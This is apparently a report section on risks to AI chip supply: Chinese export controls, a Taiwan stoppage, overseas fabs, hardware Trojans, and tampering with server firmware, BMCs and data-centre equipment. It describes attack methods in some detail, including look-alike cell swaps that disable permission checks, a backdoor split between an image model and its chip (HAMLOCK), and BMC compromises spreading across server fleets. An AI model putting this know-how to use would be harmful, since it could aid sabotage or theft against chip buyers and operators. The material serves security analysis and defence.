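China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2024 it banned, in principle, the export of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It suspended that ban for a year in November 2025. On November 24, 2026 it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Civilian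 buyers in the United States can therefore get gallium and germanium more easily than in December 2024, but they cannot count on this beyond January 2027.

Export controls on rare earths have followed a similar course. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. It paused the October rules for a year after a trade truce with Washington. The latest extension of that pause is for only two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*).

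If China ended the suspensions, other products would probably be affected before accelerators. Accelerators' processor dies are mostly silicon. Gallium goes into power electronics and optical links, germanium into optical fibre, and rare earths into the magnets and polishing materials that chip factories use. The quantities are small, so firms can hold months of stock. A ban on exports to the United States would also leave factories in Taiwan and South Korea supplied. A ban that covered those countries too would be far more serious, and China might well impose one in a war.

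### What a Taiwan stoppage would do

Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade and a war between the United States and China. It assumed that the world would lose all of Taiwan's chip production, which it put at 62% of cutting-edge logic capacity and 31% of less advanced capacity, using 2024 data. It also assumed that factories that use chips would cut output in line with supply. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips and fighting disrupts shipping.

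| First-year effect | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other chip-using industries | −30% | −65% outside China |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |

Bloomberg Economics assumes that both scenarios last a year so that they can be compared, though it thinks a real blockade would end much sooner. It considers both scenarios unlikely, and a further rise in tension, short of a major crisis, more likely. Other estimates vary widely. Vision of Humanity puts the first-year cost of a blockade at 2.8% of world output, about half of Bloomberg's figure.

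None of these figures is for accelerators. The 62% is probably too low for accelerators, because the capacity outside Taiwan includes Intel plants that mainly make Intel's own processors. Rhodium Group puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same figure, from a 2021 study. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would cut off the West's access to new AI chips altogether.

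A rough calculation supports something close to that, though mainly because of packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, but more than 90% of its CoWoS packaging and HBM. If wafers became scarce, governments or foundries could give AI chips priority over phones, but they could not do the same with packaging because AI chips already take nearly all of it. *Artificial Intelligence* puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%, and its working packaging plants are in Taiwan. Without them, about a tenth of normal accelerator output might continue, if the remaining packagers could handle the designs and Korean memory kept arriving.

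Existing chips would keep working, so AI services would continue, but growth in AI compute would slow sharply. The world's AI compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. With a tenth of the usual additions, it would grow by about 16% in a year instead of 160%. Huawei would lose less than Nvidia because its supply chain is mostly inside China, so a stoppage would also change the balance between the United States and China.

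The length of an interruption would depend on the state of the factories. In a blockade, Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks, and an idle plant could then need months to resume exports. If fighting destroyed the plants, building new ones would take years.

China could also put pressure on Taiwan without declaring a blockade. Analysts quoted by Fox News suggest that drills, inspections and restricted zones might be enough to drive away insurers and shipping companies. China practised closing off Taiwan's main ports in December 2025. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so this pressure would first affect the fuel and chemicals that arrive by sea.

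### Plants in Arizona, Japan and Europe

In July 2026, TSMC's first Arizona plant was making dies for Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, but the dies still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). These chips therefore depend on both Arizona and Taiwan. American fabrication would become a real alternative to production in Taiwan only when packaging moved as well.

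The timetable for that is slow:

- **3-nanometre chips, which Rubin needs:** TSMC finished the building in 2025. 张 reports that it now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027.
- **2-nanometre chips:** TSMC is aiming for volume production by the end of the decade, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).
- **Advanced packaging:** TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona plant in 2026, and t.media reports that it wants to start production before 2029. It has also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand packaging in the state, according to Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*.

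TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona chip plant on December 4, 2026, but has given no production date. Its planned investment in Arizona is now $265 billion. Its centre of production is staying in Taiwan, however, where 张 reports that it plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with only five or six abroad. TrendForce projected that the United States would have about 22% of advanced logic production by 2030, up from 11% in 2021, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2025). Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* reports that the American government has demanded 40% of Taiwan's chip output, which Taiwanese officials called absurd. The article also argues that the demand is impractical because factories need specialised suppliers nearby, and such a network could take years or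 decades to reproduce.

Japan could contribute more to the supply of AI chips than Europe could. TSMC plans a 3-nanometre plant in Japan, which a blockade of Taiwan would not reach, though a wider war could still disrupt Japanese ports. TSMC's German plant will make automotive and industrial chips, so it will add almost nothing to the supply of accelerators.

Nvidia GPUs with American-made dies also depend on Asia for their HBM and most of their substrates. Brackett (2026) concludes in *Supply chain* that early policy measures are "far from resolving" the concentration risk and recommends federal incentives for packaging in particular. Epoch AI's figures support that priority. Another wafer plant adds little to accelerator supply if there is nowhere else to package the dies.

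### Stockpiles and second sources

Stockpiles work well for gases and minerals, which are compact and do not become obsolete, but badly for finished accelerators. Three months of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin shipments would cost over $11 billion at the $3.7 million or more per rack that Apple reportedly paid for the previous generation. A buyer who could get that many racks would want to use them, and a newer generation would soon make them less valuable.

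Stocks also have to be in the right place. TSMC held 87 days of inventory at the end of June 2026, but a blockade would trap whatever was in Taiwan. Processor dies stored in Arizona would be equally useless without a plant that could package them.

Designing a chip for two foundries from the start is more promising, though it means paying for much of the physical design and testing twice. Tesla is using different foundries for successive generations. It chose TSMC for its AI5 chip and Samsung's new Texas plant for AI6, according to TrendForce. This gives Tesla experience with both companies but no immediate replacement for either chip.

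### Does dependence on Taiwan deter a war?

Some people think the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan makes a conflict less likely, because China would damage its own economy by attacking and the United States has a strong reason to defend the island. This is known as the "silicon shield" argument. Bloomberg Economics argued more generally in an earlier analysis that the cost of a crisis gives every side a strong incentive to avoid one. The newer estimates do show China losing more than the United States in both a blockade and a war. The Wire China reports that Taiwan's economics minister has said AI chips and servers can help ward off Chinese aggression.

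But the prospect of heavy losses deters only a government that gives them enough weight. Bloomberg Economics notes that Xi Jinping treats unification with Taiwan as central to the Communist Party's legitimacy, and it thinks a move towards formal independence could lead China to attack despite the risks. An accident between ships or aircraft could also start a conflict that neither government had chosen. The silicon shield also offers little protection against pressure short of a blockade.

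Dependence on Taiwan's chip factories might even give China a motive to invade. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in around a third of its most recent role-playing games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, which led to an invasion to seize TSMC's factories. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players were not Chinese leaders and knew that the game was about AI. Captured factories would also be hard to run without foreign parts and engineers, though China might still gain from denying chips to its rivals.

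If the shield does work, moving production abroad could weaken it. If overseas plants reduced the damage from a conflict by a fifth, the probability of conflict would have to rise by a quarter, say from 2% to 2.5% a year, to cancel the benefit. The plants now planned seem unlikely to cause a rise that large, since most new capacity will still be in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC slows down global plans due to soft demand* also points out that the United States has reasons to defend Taiwan that are unrelated to chips, including its credibility with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines.

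## Tampering with chips during design and fabrication

A chip may contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to its circuitry that someone hid during design or fabrication. Most Trojans have two parts, a trigger and a payload, according to *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues. The trigger responds to a rare condition, such as an unusual input, and activates the payload, which then does the harm, for example by leaking a secret, corrupting a calculation or stopping the chip. Until that condition occurs, the chip behaves normally and passes its tests.

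A software update cannot remove a hardware Trojan. If the Trojan is in the photomasks, every die the foundry prints with them will contain it. ACM Queue distinguishes Trojans from counterfeits, which replace the genuine chip, and from extra chips that someone adds to a finished device. Tampering with boards or firmware requires different access, and detecting it requires different checks.

### Who could make the change

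*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a chip's life into eight stages. It concludes that an attacker can insert a Trojan circuit only during design, integration (when engineers combine their own circuit blocks with bought ones) or manufacturing. The table shows who has access at each of those stages.

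| Point of access | What someone there controls | Would the finished chip still match its layout files? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit blocks | Ready-made parts of the design, which the buyer may not be able to read in full | Yes |
| Design software | The translation of logic into a layout | Yes |
| Design house | The whole design and the plan for testing it | Yes |
| Mask making | The stencils that print every die | No |
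| Foundry | The files it receives, the masks and the process | Usually not, though some process changes leave the shapes as they were |
| Packaging | The parts around the die | Yes, but the package might not match its own design |

The last column matters because the most direct check on a finished chip is to compare it with its layout. If a Trojan was already in the design when Nvidia sent its files to TSMC, the chip would match the layout and the comparison would not reveal the Trojan.

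Rekhi and colleagues rank a malicious designer as more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. On their ten-point scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer it scores 6. The designer knows the circuit best and can choose a trigger that testing is unlikely to activate, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry to somebody else's layout. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, but they are a useful corrective to most of the experiments on finished chips, which assume an honest designer and a suspect foundry. The people with a designer's knowledge of Google's TPUs include staff at Broadcom.

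An attacker at the foundry might not need the company's cooperation. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the layout files could make a small substitution, which normal production would then carry into the finished chips. Someone who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry could do the same.

### Checking the design before fabrication

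Engineers can extend their usual simulations and proofs to search a design for suspicious logic and breaches of security rules. They need the full design and a specification of what it should do. The cost is mainly skilled labour and computing time, and is small compared with the cost of discovering a fault in a manufactured chip. But these checks cannot find changes made after the design files are sent for fabrication, and they may miss misbehaviour that the specification doesn't rule out.

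The size of chip designs is another difficulty. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted Trojan-like patterns in large designs, which can have millions of internal connections. Leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Researchers usually test such detectors on much smaller, handmade public examples, so a good score on those is weak evidence that a detector would work on a GPU.

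AI tools may be more useful for ordinary security checking. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, tried this on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator design. They tested one module, which passes configuration requests to the rest of the accelerator. In their automated workflow, language models listed what needed protecting, described the threats and wrote tests, which a simulator then ran. Of 31 requests, the module forwarded 30 without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address.

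The missing check is a design weakness, not a Trojan. It may be harmless if another part of the system filters requests first, and the study does not claim that any product is exploitable. The results are encouraging about how much of the routine work a language model can do, but the study covered only one module of a small accelerator, with no planted Trojan to find. It also required the source code, so a cloud company that buys Nvidia's GPUs cannot repeat the exercise on them.

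Designers can also arrange a layout so that an attacker has little room to add anything. Knechtel and colleagues tested this in a contest with designs for a 7-nanometre process. Four teams, 23 designers in all, spent an estimated 3,240 hours defending layouts against three attackers, who spent about 1,080 hours. Even the best-defended layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

The contest made some things easier for both sides than they would be in practice. The attackers knew from the start which parts of the circuit held sensitive data. The defenders got the altered layouts back to study, whereas a foundry's customer gets only chips. The result suggests that careful layout makes a Trojan harder to insert but is not enough by itself.

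### Functional tests

In routine factory tests, a machine feeds each chip inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. These tests need no extra equipment and leave the chip intact, but they are designed to find defects, and a competent attacker chooses a trigger that normal use won't set off. If the trigger were a single 64-bit number, trying every possible number at a rate of a billion per second would take about 585 years.

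Testers therefore try to concentrate on unusual conditions. A buyer can't easily tell what is unusual inside a chip whose design is secret. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) addressed this by studying a similar chip whose design is public. They identified 368 internal events in an open processor, ranked them by how rarely they occur, and had a language model write short programs to cause them. They then ran the programs on two other small open processors, which they treated as if their designs were secret. In both, the programs caused more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events.

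That is a good result for a method that needs no Trojan-free chip for comparison. But up to a fifth of the rarest events still didn't occur, and a Trojan's trigger could require a combination of several. The tester also has to notice the harm once the trigger fires, which is hard if the payload leaks data quietly. The method also needs a public design that resembles the target, and Nvidia has not published one for its data-centre GPUs.

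### Power, timing and electromagnetic measurements

A Trojan's extra circuitry usually draws a little power and can slow nearby signals. A tester can look for those effects, or for changes in the chip's electromagnetic emissions, without knowing what the Trojan does. The measurements don't damage the chip. But *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) points out that they may require expensive external sensors and a "golden" chip, one known to be free of Trojans.

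Knechtel and colleagues object that a buyer who distrusts the foundry has nowhere else to get a golden chip (a trusted reference for comparison), because that foundry made all the chips. They add that normal variation between chips is a bigger obstacle in advanced processes. A Trojan waiting for its trigger may still leave a faint trace in the power readings, according to *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026), but manufacturing differences and noise can hide it.

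Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, tried to detect hardware Trojans without a reference chip. They held a probe over a programmable chip running a small encryption circuit and built four Trojans into the circuit in turn. Software grouped the readings by similarity, and those from an active Trojan formed a separate group.

The method detected the Trojans only while they were active. One of them switched on halfway through 1,000 inputs and stayed on, which made it much easier to detect than a Trojan that activates once a year. The method also flags a chip as suspicious only if roughly a fifth of the readings look abnormal, although Tahghigh and Salmani expect that a triggered Trojan may show up in only 2% to 5% of them. A small encryption circuit also produces much less noise than a GPU, where billions of transistors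 switch at once.

### Imaging a finished chip

Taking the chip apart can reveal added circuitry without activating its trigger, because the circuitry is there whether it is active or not. A laboratory removes material until it reaches the layer of transistors, photographs that layer with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the layout file, which the designer has but the buyer normally doesn't.

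In the best-known public experiment, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) examined four chips, each from a different manufacturing generation, from 90 to 28 nanometres. They could not alter finished chips, so one researcher altered the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). This created the same mismatch between chips and files as tampering at a foundry would.

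The analysts compared each chip's standard cells, the small ready-made logic circuits that designers place by the million, with those in its altered file. Each file omitted four of the chip's cells and listed six others as a different type. The analysts did not know where the changes were.

| Process | Cells compared | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
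| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

Added together, the chip-by-chip results published by Puschner and colleagues show that they detected 37 of 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3,410,580 cells. (The university's announcement gives about 500 false alarms and "more than 1.5 million" cells, but the chip-by-chip figures are more reliable.) All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the errors.

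Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to find out whether the misses came from poor image quality or from the cells themselves. They averaged many images of each type of cell, which removed most of the dust and noise, and compared each suspect cell with every type it might be. This method found all 40 changes and reduced the false alarms on three of the four chips.

The reanalysis also found five pairs of cell types on the 28-nanometre chip that did different jobs but looked identical in the images. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each. The changes planted in 2023 evidently didn't use these pairs. An attacker who swapped one cell for its lookalike would escape this kind of inspection however clean the images were. Dorschel and colleagues used a handful of such swaps to disable the permission checks in the design of a small open processor, but they did not manufacture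 the altered design.

As a remedy, the designer can tell the design software not to use any of the look-alike cells, so that one would stand out if it appeared in the chip. For the 28-nanometre version of the processor, this meant avoiding nine types of cell, with overheads of only 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power.

All this evidence comes from technology much older than a current accelerator. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on working out a chip's circuitry from the chip itself or its design data. Only four dealt with real chips at 22 nanometres or below, and none dealt with the newest type of transistor, which chipmakers introduced around 2022. They conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. However, they reviewed only published research, and government laboratories may well be ahead, since the equipment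 costs millions and its main users work in national security. Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from the 30 tools and datasets that researchers had released, and succeeded with only seven.

Scale would be a problem even with perfect images. The 28-nanometre images covered just under one square millimetre. The H100's processor die is about 800 square millimetres, so at the same speed one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to image a single layer. Finer features would require more detailed images, which would take longer. A laboratory could use several microscopes or examine only the most sensitive areas, but it would first have to identify those areas. At the 28-nanometre chip's false-alarm rate, every billion cells would also produce about 245,000 false alarms for someone to check.

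Imaging usually destroys the chip, so laboratories can image only a sample and can't be certain about the rest of the delivery. One sample is enough to reveal a Trojan in the masks, but if somebody altered only one batch, detection depends on which chips the laboratory samples. Dorschel and colleagues mention X-ray methods that leave the chip whole, but those that show enough detail need the beam from a particle accelerator.

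Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers with limited money start by authenticating the files sent to the foundry, restricting who can open them and logging every change. The next steps, in order, are to avoid look-alike cells, run routine functional and power tests, and inspect the chip under a microscope. This order makes sense because the early measures are cheap and work at any chip size. They don't protect against a dishonest designer or a foundry that has decided as a company to cheat. Dorschel and colleagues think no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom to alter the chip.

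### A backdoor split between chip and model

Most research on hardware Trojans concerns processors and encryption circuits. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on AI hardware that splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The model is slightly altered but gives correct answers on ordinary hardware, so programs that scan models for backdoors detect little wrong with it. On the altered chip, the system mislabels images that contain a secret pattern. The attack worked every time on three standard image-recognition tests, with hardly any loss of accuracy on normal images. The extra circuitry added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

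The study covers small custom accelerators for devices such as sensors and vehicles, and explicitly excludes GPUs. It assumes that the customer hands the model to the hardware supplier, who can then alter both the model and the hardware. But a frontier developer loads its own weights onto chips that the foundry finished months earlier, so an attacker at the foundry would also need access to the model through the developer's staff or network.

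Amgain and colleagues describe the circuitry as undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests on it because they considered such tests impractical. Their reasons are plausible, since the change is smaller than the normal variation between chips, but they have not shown experimentally that the claim is true. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that one of them, Swarup Bhunia, expects the method to work on custom chips running language models. That work is still under way.

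### How likely is a Trojan in a data-centre accelerator?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware backdoor in an AI chip. *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, found a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" for chips in general, which it attributed partly to backdoors being hard to detect. Amgain and colleagues cite backdoors in programmable military-grade chips, but acknowledge that incidents in AI accelerators have not been widely observed.

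The fact that inspectors have found no Trojans in a chip is reassuring only if they would probably have found one that was there. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular model of chip contains a Trojan. Finding none should lower that estimate to about 0.5% if inspectors would detect a Trojan 90% of the time, but only to about 4.5% if they would detect it 10% of the time. For chips made in current processes, the detection rate is probably closer to 10% than to 90%. The lack of discoveries is therefore weak evidence, and buyers have to judge the risk mostly from attackers' motives and capabilities.

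TSMC has strong commercial reasons not to tamper with the chips it makes. It manufactures for competing companies, and one proven Trojan would make all of them doubt their own chips. Customers could not switch foundries quickly, but they would have good reason to start, and governments would help them. Taiwan's government also depends on American support and has little to gain from sabotaging American chips.

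Those incentives apply to the company, not to each of its employees. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten an engineer who has access to layout files, and the engineer wouldn't bear the loss to TSMC's business. The practical obstacle is the tightly scheduled and closely checked production process. Knechtel and colleagues think the threat is realistic but concede that it is hard to prove that rogue engineers could add circuitry without disturbing that process. Swapping one cell for another should disturb it less. Neither experiment put an altered design through a working foundry, so neither shows whether an engineer could make such changes without disrupting production.

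An attacker would also have to plan far ahead, inserting the Trojan months before the chip ships and designing it to work with software and models that don't exist yet. A Trojan meant to steal model weights would have to send them out through a network that the operator may be watching. Sabotage seems a more realistic aim than theft, because making the chip fail on command requires less knowledge of future software and models.

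Attackers also have easier options than inserting a Trojan. Many chips have a manufacturing mode in which everything is open for testing, and the maker is supposed to lock it before sale. Jason Oberg, co-founder of the chip-security company Cycuity, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that an adversary who can switch this mode back on has a backdoor. The article concludes that most backdoors are probably of this simpler kind, even though a Trojan would be very valuable to an attacker. If that is right, a buyer with limited time should check the locks on test and debugging features before paying for an electron microscope. A state that wanted to disable a rival's data centres in a war might still consider a Trojan worth the effort, because it could go unnoticed for years and the victim could not patch it.

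Who is suspected of tampering also depends on who is buying the chip. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers to comply with American export rules. It cited unnamed American experts as saying that someone could track the chip or disable it remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia categorically denied the allegation. Comparing an H20 with its layout could not rule out a backdoor, because Nvidia drew the layout and could have included a backdoor in it. Chinese inspectors would need to examine the design itself, which Nvidia is unlikely to show them.

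## Tampering with boards, firmware and data-centre equipment

An attacker who finds it too difficult to insert a hardware Trojan into a chip can alter the equipment around the chip, from circuit boards and network cards to the building's cooling and electrical systems. Most of this equipment is easier to tamper with than an accelerator.

AI servers are exposed to tampering partly because they have so many suppliers. A single server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware, according to Eclypsium, an American company that sells firmware security. More people also have access to a server's parts than to the inside of a chip, which is sealed in its packaging. Staff at the board factory, the rack assembler, the freight warehouse, the reseller and the data centre can all open a server. The risk continues after installation. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that American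 and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centres, where an intruder could plant a spying device or alter a machine by hand.

Firmware is even easier to tamper with, because manufacturers expect customers to replace it. An attacker with the right access can use the ordinary update process and leave no physical trace. Buyers also look less closely at these parts, and few will ask what else a power unit's controller can do if the unit supplies the right voltage.

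An extra component on a board can show up in a photograph or an X-ray, while finding an extra circuit inside a chip takes an electron microscope. A careful attacker therefore has a reason to change the firmware instead of the board.

### What an attacker could reach through each part

| Part | What it does | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Lets operators restart a server, monitor it and replace its firmware remotely | Take over the server, change its other firmware or damage it |
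| Network card | Moves data between the server's memory and the network | Copy or alter data, possibly including model weights |
| Optical transceiver | Converts electrical signals to light and back at each end of a fibre | Cut or slow the link |
| Power unit | Converts the building's electricity to the voltages the server needs | Shut servers down or damage them |
| Cooling controller | Runs the pumps, valves and fans | Make servers overheat, slow down or switch off |

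The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the most useful component to an attacker. It has its own processor and network connection, and it keeps working when the rest of the server is off. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that it runs outside the operating system, where antivirus programs cannot monitor it. An attacker in control of a BMC could install malware, restart the server endlessly or raise voltages until the hardware breaks. Stealing model weights this way may be harder because recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode that stops the rest of the server from reading their data, although the operator has to turn it on.

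Network cards in AI clusters can read and write memory directly, including the accelerators' memory, so that thousands of chips can share data quickly. Altered firmware on a card could use this access to copy data and send it out over the network.

Specialists disagree about whether optical transceivers pose a security risk. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, sees "no bona fide security risk" in them. It argues that a transceiver only converts signals, stores nothing and has no outside management connection, and that cloud companies often encrypt the link anyway. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy adviser, says in Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* that transceivers "definitely pose a risk".

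Cignal AI makes the stronger argument about theft. A trillion-weight model could pass through an 800-gigabit-per-second link in about ten seconds, but a transceiver can't store the model's 1,000 gigabytes and has no separate connection for sending them elsewhere. Sabotage is more plausible because modern transceivers contain a small processor with its own firmware. Tampered firmware could shut down the transceiver on a chosen date, which would cut its link even if the traffic were encrypted.

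Power and cooling controllers are also better targets for sabotage than for theft. Accelerators slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so an attack on the cooling would probably interrupt work rather than destroy chips. Damage to a large transformer would be more serious because a replacement can take years to arrive. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes one attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

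### How one compromise can spread

Operators manage thousands of servers remotely by connecting their baseboard management controllers (BMCs) to a management network, which is usually separate from the network that carries the AI work. The management software has to reach every BMC, and unless the operator has divided the network, the BMCs can also reach each other.

The Ars Technica article *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* warns that one compromised BMC can lead an attacker to all the others. Servers bought together usually run the same firmware, so a flaw in one is probably present in all of them. Shared passwords create the same risk. Eclypsium describes an extreme case in which thousands of servers restart repeatedly and staff can stop them only by going to the machines.

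A Vera Rubin rack has 18 trays of accelerators, each with at least one BMC, so a thousand racks have at least 18,000 BMCs. If an attacker altered one tray during shipping, a buyer who opened one tray in every hundred would have a 1% chance of finding it. That tray could threaten the whole cluster on an undivided network, but if the operator had split the network into small sections, the attacker might reach only one rack.

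Network layout may therefore matter more than catching every altered part. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends isolating management networks and protecting them as the most sensitive in the building. It adds that operators have no point at which to inspect traffic on the links between accelerators, so an intruder there would be hard to notice.

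### Flaws in BMC firmware

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw let a remote attacker bypass the login and take full control. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight H100s.

AMI released a fix that month. Each server maker then had to add it to its own firmware, and each operator had to take servers offline to install it. Nobody had reported any attacks when Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, but on June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16 as the deadline for action. The listing is evidence that attackers target BMCs, but CISA published no details of the attacks, so it doesn't show that anyone has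 reached an AI cluster this way.

Other flaws in this firmware have been hard to fix. Nvidia's security researchers found that some Supermicro BMCs did not properly check whether a firmware update was genuine, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. The security company Binarly then bypassed the fix and found a second flaw of the same kind, and Supermicro released more updates that September. An attacker needed administrator access first, but could then install firmware that would survive a complete reinstallation of the server's software. Supermicro said it knew of no attacks.

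In April 2024, Binarly reported that BMCs in some Intel and Lenovo servers still contained an old bug in a small web-server program. The program's developers had fixed it in 2018, but nobody had passed the fix on. By the time Binarly noticed, Intel and Lenovo no longer supported the affected models and did not plan to patch them.

Eclypsium showed in 2019 that a customer renting a whole physical server from a cloud company could alter its BMC firmware and leave the change in place for the next customer. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend on their cloud companies to check the firmware between customers.

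Nobody has shown that any of these flaws was deliberate. An accidental flaw usually affects every server of a given model and can be exploited by anyone who finds it, whereas a saboteur could secretly plant one in a single shipment. Examining the code may not show whether a flaw was deliberate, because a competent saboteur would make it look like a mistake. Firmware that differs from the manufacturer's own copy is better evidence of intent.

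A government can also exploit a flaw it did not create. *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that Chinese law lets the state compel companies to leave flaws unrepaired as well as to insert them. A flaw left unrepaired would be accidental in origin, so an investigator would find nothing in the firmware to suggest that someone had planted it.

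### Equipment intercepted in transit

The best-documented case of planted hardware involves the United States. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a June 2010 internal newsletter from the National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden had leaked. An NSA manager described in it how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to its targets abroad. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would connect back to the agency, then repackaged it and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a Cisco box.

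Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. The company later began shipping some sensitive customers' orders to unrelated addresses, so that interceptors would not know which boxes to open.

The newsletter is strong evidence because it is the agency's own account of its work. It concerns network equipment from before the AI boom, but the method doesn't require the manufacturer's help and would work on a server. A complete AI rack would be hard to intercept today because it weighs more than a tonne, costs millions of dollars and has a customer waiting for it. Spare network cards and power units travel in ordinary boxes and would be much easier to intercept.

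### The 2018 dispute over Supermicro boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be placed on Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories in China. It said the chips gave attackers a way into the servers through the BMC and had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people.

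Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro tested samples of its boards, including versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

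The number of sources and the feasibility of such an attack support Bloomberg's account. A security researcher showed in December 2018 that a small device on a Supermicro board could tamper with the BMC's firmware as it loaded. But nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. If the chips had reached almost 30 companies, many engineers would have had a chance to find one and a strong career incentive to report it. The companies also risked legal trouble with investors if their denials were false. The central claim is therefore probably wrong, at least on the scale Bloomberg described, though a smaller operation could have stayed secret.

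CSIS argues that American firms remain vulnerable to tampering in Chinese factories even if the story is false. That is true, but it is a reason to inspect boards, not evidence that anyone has altered them. (The 2026 smuggling case involving Supermicro servers is a separate matter.)

### Which parts come from China

China makes few of the most advanced chips in Western AI servers but a large share of the equipment that connects and powers them. Optical transceivers are the clearest example. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) reports that one Nvidia GB200 cluster needs nearly 18,500 of them. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's transceivers in 2025 and took about 60% of the revenue from those used for data communication, according to Counterpoint figures in Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026).

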